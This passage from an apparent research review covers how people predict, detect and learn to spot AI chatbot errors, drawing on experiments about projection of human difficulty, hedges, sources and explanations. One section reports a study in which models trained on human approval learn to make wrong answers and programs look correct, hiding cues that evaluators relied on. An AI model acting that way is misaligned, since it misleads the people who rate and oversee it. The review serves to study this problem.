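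The larger difference is harder to interpret because the problem that participants were forecasting was always hard. They may have raised their forecasts after a success on a hard problem because it suggested high ability, or simply because the two problems were similar. If similarity explained the forecasts after failures, failing a hard problem should have lowered them more than failing an easy one, but the reverse happened. The 5-point difference after failures is therefore better evidence that people infer ability from how hard a problem is for humans.

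Errors also differ in how much they seem like ones a person would make. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a set of answers that people have checked, so when it fails, it gives a sound answer to a different question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey may explain where in the car to put the seat or discuss brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but the first mistake is more understandable.

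The researchers labelled about 2,200 real exchanges and selected five pairs. In each pair, two users had asked the same thing in different words and both had received useless answers, but one misunderstanding was much more reasonable than the other. The researchers chose the pairs using parents' ratings of how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in that way.

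In the experiment, 905 current or expecting parents read three useful answers followed by two useless ones. One group saw the more reasonable errors and the other saw the less reasonable ones. After each exchange, participants estimated the chance that Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly. The two failures lowered the estimates in both groups, but the drop was 80% larger in the group that saw the less reasonable errors. At the end, 39% of that group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group.

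Within three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) had used Dewey. Because these numbers are so small, the effect on later use is much less certain than the effect on beliefs.

Because the researchers randomly assigned the errors, the experiment is good evidence that an odd error lowers people's confidence more than an understandable one. It is weaker evidence that people are wrong to react this way. Both groups judged the same chatbot, so their different estimates could not both be right, and Dreyfuss and Raux point out that Dewey is highly accurate overall. But someone who has read only five answers cannot know that, and chatbots that confuse car seats with baby food may well be worse on average than those that don't. Participants also estimated only Dewey's overall accuracy, not which questions it would get wrong.

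### From one question to another

A user who has seen a model answer a chemistry question has to judge how well it will answer questions about biology, law or arithmetic. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this judgement the *human generalisation function*. Its inputs are a question the model has already answered, the model's answer and a new question. Its output is how strongly the person believes the model will get the new question right.

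An online survey collected 18,972 judgements. Respondents first estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw how it had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections. MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard contains tasks meant to be difficult for language models.

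When the researchers paired questions at random, most pairs did not change people's beliefs. To avoid collecting thousands of unchanged estimates, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to identify pairs likely to change beliefs, and used more of these pairs as the survey went on.

BERT predicted fairly well when people would change their minds. Given the text of both questions and whether the first had been answered correctly, it reached an area under the curve of 0.81 on 492 new pairs. A baseline that used only whether the first answer was right reached 0.60, and one that also used whether the two questions came from the same task reached 0.69. These figures measure how predictable people's reactions are, not how well people predict AI errors. They suggest that respondents generalised in similar ways, since a program could learn the pattern.

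BERT would probably score below 0.81 on ordinary pairs. Vafa and colleagues took two-thirds of the test pairs from the 1% that their program ranked as most likely to change beliefs, and the rest from the 1% it ranked as least likely. Extreme cases like these, and like the photographs that fool every classifier, are easier to separate than typical ones.

Wrong answers seem to change people's beliefs more often than right ones. For 10,000 random pairs, BERT's predicted probability of a change averaged 0.46 when the first answer was wrong and 0.32 when it was right. These reactions are simulated, although Vafa and colleagues say they mirror a pattern in the survey responses. The difference may be sensible, since people who already expect a chatbot to answer a question correctly learn little from a right answer but have reason to reconsider after a wrong one.

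People may also generalize more broadly from a wrong answer than from a right one. After a right answer, knowing whether the two questions came from the same task raised the area under the curve for predicting belief revision from 0.50 to 0.68, so people were more likely to revise their beliefs within a task than across tasks. After a wrong answer, the same information raised it only to 0.56, so the boundaries between tasks mattered much less. The content of the questions still mattered after wrong answers, because BERT reached 0.78.

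BERT's predictions for individual pairs of questions suggest that people use topic similarity and difficulty as cues. It predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry was likely to change beliefs about a question on metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom was unlikely to change beliefs about arithmetic. It also predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would make little difference to expectations for a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong one would make more. The last pattern fits the theory that failing an easy task signals low ability. Vafa and colleagues warn that such interpretations do not always hold. The use of these two cues is inferred, because the researchers did not vary either one while holding the other fixed.

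People can mispredict whether a model will answer a question correctly even when they have seen the answer to one that looks almost the same. Some respondents who saw a right answer to a puzzle about football players swapping positions became more confident about a very similar puzzle. Llama-2 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, solved the first and failed the second. It also worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic arithmetic question. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a related problem, which is that language models frequently pass one test of a concept but fail another that would be easy for a person who understood it. People expect a model that can define a metaphor to recognise one, because a person who can do the first can usually do the second.

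### Expecting one general ability

Kelly and colleagues studied whether people think an AI system can be good at one subject and bad at another. They used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' abilities and the difficulty of questions from the pupils' answers. In its simplest form, the number of correct answers depends on a − d, where a is the pupil's ability and d is the difficulty of the questions. The researchers applied the same formula to participants' estimates of the AI's scores, and inferred from these estimates how much ability each participant attributed to the AI (a) and how difficult she thought the questions were for it (d).

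They compared a version of the model that gave the AI a single ability with one that gave it a separate ability in each of the four trivia topics (art history, video games, cities and maths). The second version predicted participants' later estimates slightly better. It typically assigned a probability of about 18% to the estimate a participant actually made, compared with 16% for the single-ability version and 8% for random guessing among the 13 possible scores. Participants therefore did form some idea of the AI's strengths and weaknesses.

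However, participants expected an AI system's abilities in different topics to correlate much more strongly than another person's. Those who got feedback about an inaccurate AI lowered their estimates for all four topics by similar amounts, even though their first estimates for maths and video games had been too low. After 16 sets with feedback, their estimates still differed less between topics than the true scores did. Participants who had seen an accurate AI's results still rated it about 0.6 points out of 12 higher than an equally accurate person.

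Kelly and colleagues call the expectation of uniform ability a "general intelligence" bias. It is less clear whether this expectation would be wrong for a real system, because the AI in the experiment combined different models. According to the appendix to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, the researchers chose a model for each topic separately so that its accuracy would match a person's. The inaccurate AI, for instance, used one model that got 29% of the art questions right and another that got 63% of the maths questions right. A single model's abilities may be more closely correlated across topics, in which case participants' expectation might be less wrong for other AIs.

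*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people's beliefs about how an AI system performs on one task carried over to other tasks, and suggests that users form one overall picture of the system. Chatbots may encourage this by offering many abilities through one interface. A user who finds that a chatbot writes fluently may expect it to be equally reliable on facts or travel plans.

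When researchers ask users where a chatbot fails, users mention the topic of the question. In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), people said that ChatGPT often made errors on highly specific or technical topics, and one thought it was more reliable on logical or factual questions than on analysis of society. These are self-reports, so they don't show how much weight people actually give to topic or whether topic predicts errors.

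### Whether more capable models are easier to predict

If people generalise wrongly, a better model could do worse on the questions they choose to give it. Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models. The first can answer only arithmetic questions. The second can also answer questions on multivariable calculus, but fails on the simpler single-variable kind. A user who understands the first model gives it only arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. She assumes the second can do all mathematics. If she gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong, even though it can answer everything the first model can.

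To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations fit eight language models. For one question, the score is

y · b + α (1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and b is the person's belief that it will be right. Belief therefore earns credit on questions the model gets right, and doubt earns credit on questions it gets wrong. The researchers add up the scores and divide by the highest possible total, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

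The weight α reflects how serious errors are. It corresponds to a user who gives the model a question only if her confidence b is at least α / (1 + α). She needs to be 50% confident when α = 1 and 99% confident when α = 99. At α = 99, doubting a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as believing a right one. GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at the 50% threshold and lowest at 99%. Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored lowest at 50% and highest at 99%.

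| | 50% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Always saying 62%, model right 80% of the time | 0.572 | 0.389 |
| Always saying 62%, model right 40% of the time | 0.476 | 0.382 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. A plausible reason is that people see more right answers from a more accurate model, so they expect it to do better on all questions, including those it gets wrong.

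The last two rows of the table, invented for comparison, show how poorly this score measures people's ability to predict errors. They describe someone who says 62% for every question, so her predictions don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. At the 50% threshold, she scores nearly 0.1 higher with the more accurate model because it is right more often. At the 99% threshold, her score depends almost entirely on her doubt about wrong answers, which is always 38%, so she scores nearly the same with both models. GPT-4's first place at the 50% threshold could therefore come from its accuracy alone.

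GPT-4's last place at 99% suggests more misplaced confidence, since someone who always said 62% would score slightly higher with the more accurate model. But the effect is small. If GPT-4 was right on 80% of the questions and Alpaca on 40%, the scores imply that, on questions the model got wrong, people's expectations of a correct answer were only about two percentage points higher for GPT-4. Among the other six models, larger ones also tended to score lower, so the difference may be real, but it would rarely change a user's decision.

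The forecasts behind these scores were simulated human beliefs, which BERT generated for 500 random pairs of questions after training on the survey. The respondents had judged an unnamed, hypothetical language model, so their answers could not reflect what people believed about GPT-4 in particular. Each simulated belief was also based on a single earlier answer, while a regular user may have seen hundreds. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that people may generalise in different ways, and that this may change as they get to know the models.

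### Dividing work between people and an AI system

Projection may also affect which tasks people hand over to an AI system. Suppose a manager fully projects human difficulty and sees an AI beat her staff on hard problems. She concludes that it has more ability than they do and must be better at easy problems too, so she gives it everything. If it does worse than her staff, she gives it nothing. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, in their model, someone who fully projects never settles on using the AI for only one kind of task, even when that would be best. She may settle on not using it at all, because without using it she sees no results that could change her mind.

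One experiment tested whether people would divide work better if the AI seemed less human. It used an easy set of maths problems, coloured blue, and a hard set, coloured green, chosen so that the AI did equally well on both.

| | Blue (easy) | Green (hard) |
|---|---|---|
| People's success rate | 78% | 23% |
| AI's success rate | 66% | 66% |

Participants practised on 60 blue and green problems, choosing a person or the AI to solve each one and seeing whether their choice succeeded. They then decided who would solve ten more problems of each colour. The best choice was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI.

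One group met the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group read about a "black box", described without comparing it to a person. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI both sets of problems, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The best choice was made by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group.

The evidence that the black-box description improved decisions is weak. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the description also reduced the share who gave the AI everything, but it did not increase the share who made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux found signs that many of these participants had misjudged which set was harder for people, and then recruited the second sample of 117 people and described the sets as grade-school and high-school level. The improvement appeared only in the second sample and was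 barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

The black-box description also lowered people's general expectations of the AI, which could by itself have discouraged them from giving it all the problems. But the difference in full adoption remained when the researchers adjusted for initial expectations. In the Morgan group, people who expected the AI to do well on easy problems tended to expect the same on hard ones, whereas in the black-box group the two expectations were unrelated by the end of practice.

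Giving all of the final 20 problems to the AI would not have lowered the score much in this task. It would solve 13.2 problems on average, compared with 14.4 for the best choice and 10.1 for using only people. Most participants avoided this mistake even with Morgan, and 55% settled on the division of work that someone who fully projected would never keep. The coloured borders probably helped, because the researchers had already sorted the problems into two sets and participants only had to compare success rates within each.

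## Experiments on spotting errors in answers people can see

In several experiments, people who could see an AI system's answers told right ones from wrong ones barely better than chance. This should be easier than predicting errors in advance, because people can also see how long an answer is, how sure it sounds, whether it cites sources, whether it contradicts itself and whether it matches what they already thought.

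### What the model's probabilities reveal and what readers believe

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared two estimates of whether a model's answer was right. The first was the model's internal confidence, which users normally can't see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For short-answer questions, it was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true. The second came from people who saw only the question and the model's explanation.

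The *calibration gap* is the difference in calibration between these two sets of probabilities, and the *discrimination gap* is the difference in discrimination.

In the experiments, 301 people each judged 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations the models normally gave. In the second, 179 people read explanations that the researchers had varied in length and in how certain they sounded.

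| | Model's internal confidence | People, usual wording | People, wording matched to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Area under the curve, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Area under the curve, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Area under the curve, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

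The researchers calculated the calibration error by grouping estimates of similar size and averaging the gap between each group's stated confidence and its share of correct answers. An error of 0.26 means the estimates were off by 26 percentage points on average. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

The choice of questions may have made people look more overconfident than they are. The researchers picked questions evenly across levels of model confidence, so questions the model was unsure about were more common than usual. GPT-4o mini got 85% of 5,000 trivia questions right but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment, so someone who correctly expected 85% in general would have been 22 points too high. But the selection barely changed PaLM 2's accuracy, which was about 50% on both sets, and people's estimates for PaLM 2 were the worst calibrated.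 The selection matters less for the discrimination gap, because a general overestimate doesn't affect it.

In the second experiment, each answer came with one of nine explanations, which combined three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") with three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest gave only the answer and the level of certainty, in about nine words. People were more confident that an answer was right when its explanation was longer. But the area under the curve was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest, so the extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The student in the lens model example instead distrusted long answers, but length was unrelated to the errors there too.

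The wording in this experiment was also unrelated to the model's internal confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording and confidence happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. On those trials, the area rose to between 0.65 and 0.69 (last column of the table). The participants were the same and could not know which trials matched, so the improvement came from the cue's validity rather than from people using it differently.

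This was a simulation, and it probably overstates the benefit because the researchers chose the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the boundaries they tried, the area for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 instead of 0.69 and the calibration error was 0.20 instead of 0.15. Both averages are still better than the results with the usual wording.

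### Length and fluency

A long answer may persuade people because it gives reasons, and good reasons could help them detect errors. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from an invented system called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's answers with GPT-4o and the AI search engine Perplexity in the summer of 2024, and half the answers each person saw were wrong. Some answers were a single sentence, and others added an explanation, links to three sources, or both. Participants never learned whether they or Theta had been right.

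| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% | 48% |
| Sources | 32% | 27% | 53% |
| Explanation and sources | 23% | 20% | 52% |

Someone who accepted every answer from Theta would have scored 50%. Explanations made people reject fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones, so they mainly made people less suspicious instead of helping them spot errors. When there were no sources, people gave GPT-4o's explanations almost the same rating for how well they justified right answers (5.52 out of 7) and wrong ones (5.51).

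In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) studied people who rated answers from several unnamed chatbots over three rounds. Evaluators often confused the separate criteria they had for qualities such as correctness, relevance, consistency and grounding in evidence. They missed factual mistakes and distortions of meaning because of fluent language, a clear structure and plausible-looking citations. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on these surface features and accepted well-formed but wrong answers.

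The tasks and the rating forms both changed between rounds, so fatigue, harder material or a different form could each have contributed. The researchers also did not compare fluent and clumsy versions of the same answer, which is needed to measure the effect of fluency itself.

### Expressed uncertainty

People rely much more on answers that sound sure. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 92% after "I'm quite sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The paper's listed rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the 40-point difference between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is less precise than it looks. The much larger difference between doubt and certainty is hard to attribute to chance.

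*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested hedges on more realistic answers. The study used eight yes-or-no medical questions and the answers Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave to them in July 2023, four of which were wrong. One group of participants saw the answers without hedges. For two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and in general terms for the other ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…"). A fourth group saw no AI answers. All 404 participants could search the internet.

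| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| First-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| General hedges | 78% | 68% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% |

The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. Yet participants who saw first-person hedges were right more often than those who saw none. The group averages imply that they accepted roughly half of the wrong answers, compared with roughly two-thirds for those who saw no hedges, while still accepting nearly all of the right ones.

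Hedges most likely helped by prompting people to check the answers. People in the first-person group said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others, though they were about equally accurate on both. Seeing some hedges may have made them more careful with all the answers. A warning can therefore help people spot errors even when it is unrelated to whether an answer is wrong, as long as they are able and willing to check.

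The group without AI still did slightly better than any other group, and almost everyone in it searched the internet. Participants who had the AI nevertheless tended to agree that they understood what its answers were based on and when they might be wrong. Their average rating was about 4 out of 5 whether or not they saw hedges.

When people can't check an answer, a hedge helps them only if the system hedges more often when it is wrong. In SciPredict, models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, so it would have given readers little help in spotting errors.

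### Sources

Readers can treat the presence of source links as a cue, or they can open the links and check whether the sources support the answer. In the Theta experiment, only checking the sources could help readers spot errors, because the researchers included or left out links independently of whether the answer was right.

Participants often used the first cue anyway. Some wrote that links made an answer more credible or that missing links were a red flag, and 29 said they had rejected answers for lacking sources. That rule would have led them to reject correct answers as well as wrong ones.

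Opening the links was more useful, because the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and participants opened any links for only about a quarter of the answers that had them.

| | Opened a source | Did not open a source |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when Theta was right | 82% | 75% |
| Correct when Theta was wrong | 37% | 24% |
| Average time on the question | 2.1 minutes | 1.1 minutes |

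Kim and colleagues did not assign people to open links, so those who did may have been more careful already. Yet people who opened links still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. They may have skimmed the page, missed the relevant passage or failed to see that it contradicted Theta.

People do not reliably report how they use sources. In the medical-question experiment, participants said they had based 64% to 72% of their answers partly on their own reading of the linked sources, but they had opened links for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the link titles as reading the sources. One participant assumed that an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

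Sources are also less dependable outside such experiments. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI search engines that found many inaccurate citations and unsupported statements. Readers who treat the presence of links as a sign of accuracy are especially easy to mislead if the system also gives links for its wrong answers.

### Contradictions

An answer that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere. Of the 12 explanations that Theta gave for wrong answers, three contained a contradiction, while none of the 12 explanations for right answers did. One of the three claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million.

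Someone who rejected only the contradictory explanations would have caught a quarter of the errors without rejecting any right answers. Across these 24 explanations, contradiction correlated with error at about 0.38. Participants' rejections of answers with explanations but no sources correlated with error at about −0.06. Contradiction might be a weaker cue in ordinary answers, because the researchers had asked GPT-4o to explain why a given wrong answer was correct, and arguing for an answer it would not have produced itself may lead to more contradictions.

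People used contradictions in the explanations as a cue, but only slightly. They accepted 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations and 73% of those with no explanation. The contradictions therefore removed the persuasive effect of the explanation but did little more. The comparison was not controlled, because the contradictions occurred in the answers to three particular questions, and people may have had other reasons to doubt those answers.

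Contradictions can also appear between a chatbot's answers. In an earlier part of the same project, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT gave one participant 2008 as the year of Tesla's first car and later gave 2006. He asked it three more rounds of questions about the individual facts and reached the right answer.

Asking ChatGPT follow-up questions did not usually help participants spot its errors. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine. When they repeated the tasks with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong, they gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. One reason they gave for the increase was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer, but a model can repeat a mistake as easily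 as a correct answer. The agents in METR's tests also tended to fail the same task repeatedly.

### Agreement with the reader's own answer

Readers often have some idea of the answer already, and the AI's answer either matches it or doesn't. How useful this cue is depends on how often the reader is right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the student's first thought is right with probability p, the chatbot is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. If they agree, the probability that the chatbot is right is

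pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

With a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, this gives:

| Student's first thought is right | Chatbot right when they agree | Chatbot right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 63% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 40% | 73% | 86% |

If a student is right 70% of the time, her agreement with an AI's answer is evidence that the answer is correct. It is not evidence either way if she is guessing, and it is evidence against the answer on questions where common beliefs are mostly false.

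For the Theta experiment, Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. When Theta gave just a one-sentence answer, participants had little to go on except their own beliefs, and they rejected 33% of its right answers but only 22% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident in their final answers when Theta was wrong. They probably judged Theta's answers by whether they matched their own beliefs, as they would on ordinary questions, where agreement is more often a valid cue.

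In another experiment, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants in *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (2023) agreed with 89% of a question-answering system's right answers and 61% of its wrong ones, even though they lacked the background information needed to judge the answers.

*Why not both?* (2023) reports that people's confidence in their own answers also affected how often they agreed with a model and how often they switched to its answer. The model mainly helped them when they were uncertain and it was highly confident. Relying more on a system when unsure is sensible, provided that people are more likely to be wrong when they feel unsure.

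The formula assumes that the person and the AI make independent errors, which may not be true. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) examined images that a model had passed on to people. Without seeing the model's prediction, people performed at about chance on the images the model got wrong and much better on those it got right, so they had little knowledge of their own to correct the model's mistakes. When they saw its wrong predictions, their accuracy fell below chance.

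Face matching produces a similar drop. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), people decided whether two photographs showed the same man. For each pair, they were given the verdict of a face-recognition program that was right about 93% of the time. In the first of three experiments, with 94 participants, people performed 19.3% better when the verdict was right than when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they also did worse than their average without AI. In the third experiment, with 75 participants, performance was 29.2% lower when the verdict was wrong.

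The program gave no written reasons, so fluent language could not have caused the drop. Participants saw both faces and could in principle have overruled the program. But only 14 of the 192 pairs in the first experiment came with a wrong verdict, and those pairs may have been harder for people too. The experiment with deferred images suggests that difficulty and wrong predictions both matter, because people did poorly on images the model got wrong even without seeing its predictions, and did worse when they saw them.

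### How training on approval can weaken cues

Training a system on people's judgements can change how reliably a cue signals an error. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the language model to get higher predicted ratings. This adjustment can make wrong answers correct or only make them look correct, and the latter may be easier when the correct answer is hard to find.

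Suppose a fifth of a model's wrong answers contradict themselves and none of its right answers do. People reject the contradictory answers, so training on their approval discourages them. Users benefit if the model learns to give the right answer instead. But if it only learns to make the same wrong answer consistent, it makes as many errors as before and readers lose a reliable sign of them. This can happen to any cue people use, because training on approval reinforces whatever they take as a sign of correctness.

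Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge answers that models gave before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, the models answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for their answers. In the other, they wrote short programs. The models were based on Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B, and were small even by the standards of the time.

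For the reading questions, the researchers trained one version on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers, and another on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests. The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers to judge each answer within 3 minutes, and 10 students who could program to judge each program within 10 minutes.

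| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. On the reading questions, guessing would be wrong half the time, so the evaluators did worse than guessing after the second kind of training. They put in no less effort after training, using their full three minutes on the reading questions both times and spending slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds instead of 540).

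The evaluators' comments show which cues training removed. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. One began by defending option A and ended up defending option B. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. They were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and a wrong program could pass all of them.

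Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their errors misled evaluators far less often. Reinforcement learning in general is therefore unlikely to be the cause, and the result suggests that developers can avoid much of the problem when they can check answers reliably.

The time limits probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely on the argument. The reward for programs also only approximated human approval, although its correlation with the evaluators' judgements (0.59) was nearly as high as that between two evaluators (0.63).

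The experiment does not show how much less valid the cues have become in commercial systems, where training may improve accuracy as well as approval. Suppose a model gets 20% of answers wrong and users catch half of those errors, so 10% of its answers mislead them. If training cuts the error rate to 12% but users then catch only a fifth of the errors, 9.6% of answers mislead them, which is slightly fewer than before even though users have become much worse at spotting errors.

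In the Theta experiment, people rated GPT-4o's explanations equally highly for right and wrong answers. This would be expected if training on approval had removed useful cues, but without ratings of the same model before that training, we can't tell whether it was the cause. Steyvers and colleagues mention RLHF as one possible reason why explanations sound surer than the model's internal confidence warrants. Another possible reason is that a language model, after stating an answer, continues with text that fits it, which would make explanations sound too sure even without training on approval.

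### Missing a cue, misjudging it and being unable to check

Acceptance rates alone do not show whether a person missed a cue, gave it the wrong weight or lacked the knowledge to check. The people who accepted Theta's claim about Brazil may not have compared the two population figures, or may have noticed the conflict and assumed one figure was a slip. A researcher could separate these two explanations by asking people to mark any contradictions before they judge the answer. At least some participants did notice contradictions, since nineteen later mentioned them as a reason for rejecting answers.

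When people respond to a cue that they have seen but that doesn't predict whether an answer is correct, the error is clearly in how much weight they give it. The clearest example is explanation length in Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment. Drawing more attention to length would not help, and might make people rely on it more.

People can respond well to the cues and still not know the right answer. When the wording of explanations matched the model's internal confidence, people got better at recognising which multiple-choice answers were likely to be wrong, but their own final answers did not become more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they replaced it, their answer was right in 33% of cases, while the model's had been right in 39%. Recognising doubtful answers more reliably would still have helped someone who could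 pass them to an expert.

People who thought they knew a topic well were not clearly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it than people who did not. The area under the curve was 0.60 for the first group and 0.58 for the second.

In *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, people accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers when they were given the necessary background text, and they accepted right answers as often as without it. But when they misjudged an answer, they were more confident in their mistake than people who had not seen the text.

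## Experiments on learning failure cues from experience

Participants in the Theta experiment never found out which answers were wrong, so they had no chance to improve. People who regularly use an AI system sometimes do find out, and could learn from this which cues to trust. In the lens model studies that Karelaia and Hogarth gathered, outcome feedback alone had no clear effect on how well people used cues. But in several experiments with AI systems, people learned quickly from outcomes alone, mostly with few cues, strong links between cues and errors, and frequent errors.

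### How people learn the weight of a cue

Psychologists study this kind of learning with a task called *multiple-cue probability learning*. On each trial, a participant sees several cues, predicts an outcome and then learns the actual outcome. For example, she might see a patient's symptoms, predict whether he has a disease and then find out. Because the cues are imperfect, she can learn little from a single outcome about which cue misled her.

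The simplest account of how people learn in such tasks is the *delta rule*, which Hoffmann, von Helversen and Rieskamp (2019), in *Testing Learning Mechanisms of Rule-Based Judgment*, compared with several alternatives. It assumes that a person's judgement, ĵ, is a weighted sum of the cues. After she learns the outcome, y, the weight on each cue changes by

Δw_i = λ · x_i · (y − ĵ)

where x_i is the value of the cue and λ is the learning rate.

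Suppose the student who checks a chatbot's answers has a baseline suspicion of 0.10. She adds 0.10 if the answer sounds hesitant, 0.40 if the question looks hard and 0.20 if the answer is long. The chatbot gives a long, hesitant answer to an easy question, so she puts the chance of an error at 0.40. The answer is wrong, so y is 1 and her prediction error is 0.60. If λ is 0.1, the baseline and the weights on hesitancy and length each rise by 0.06. The weight on difficulty doesn't change, because the question was easy.

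Length has gained as much weight as hesitancy, even though only hesitancy is related to errors. The rule corrects this when the student sees long answers that are right. If the next question is easy and the answer is long, confident and correct, her weight on length drops from 0.26 to about 0.22, and her weight on hesitancy stays at 0.16.

With enough practice, the delta rule leads to nearly the best possible weights, but people often fall short of them. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore tested a version with limited capacity, which caps the sum of the weights. If an update pushes the sum over the cap, the model subtracts the same amount from every weight, stopping at zero. After the wrong answer, the student's three cue weights add up to 0.82. If her capacity were 0.70, each weight would drop by 0.04, so she would become less suspicious of hard questions without having learned anything about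 them. A person with a small capacity may end up ignoring weak but valid cues. The cap also helps by keeping one surprising outcome from changing the weights too much.

### When the cues change their importance

To compare these models, Hoffmann and colleagues had 51 people estimate how many small animals a cartoon creature had caught, on a scale from 0 to 50. The cues were the size of its ears and nose and the number of its hairs and stripes, each scored from 0 to 5. For the first 200 trials, the correct answer was 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄, where each x is a cue's score. It then became 4x₃ + 6x₄, which dropped the two cues that had mattered most and gave the most weight to the one that had mattered least. Participants saw the correct answer after every trial. They knew that the task might change, but not when.

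| Block of 25 trials | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| First | 9.1 |
| Eighth, just before the change | 6.2 |
| Ninth, just after the change | 10.6 |
| Sixteenth and last | 7.4 |

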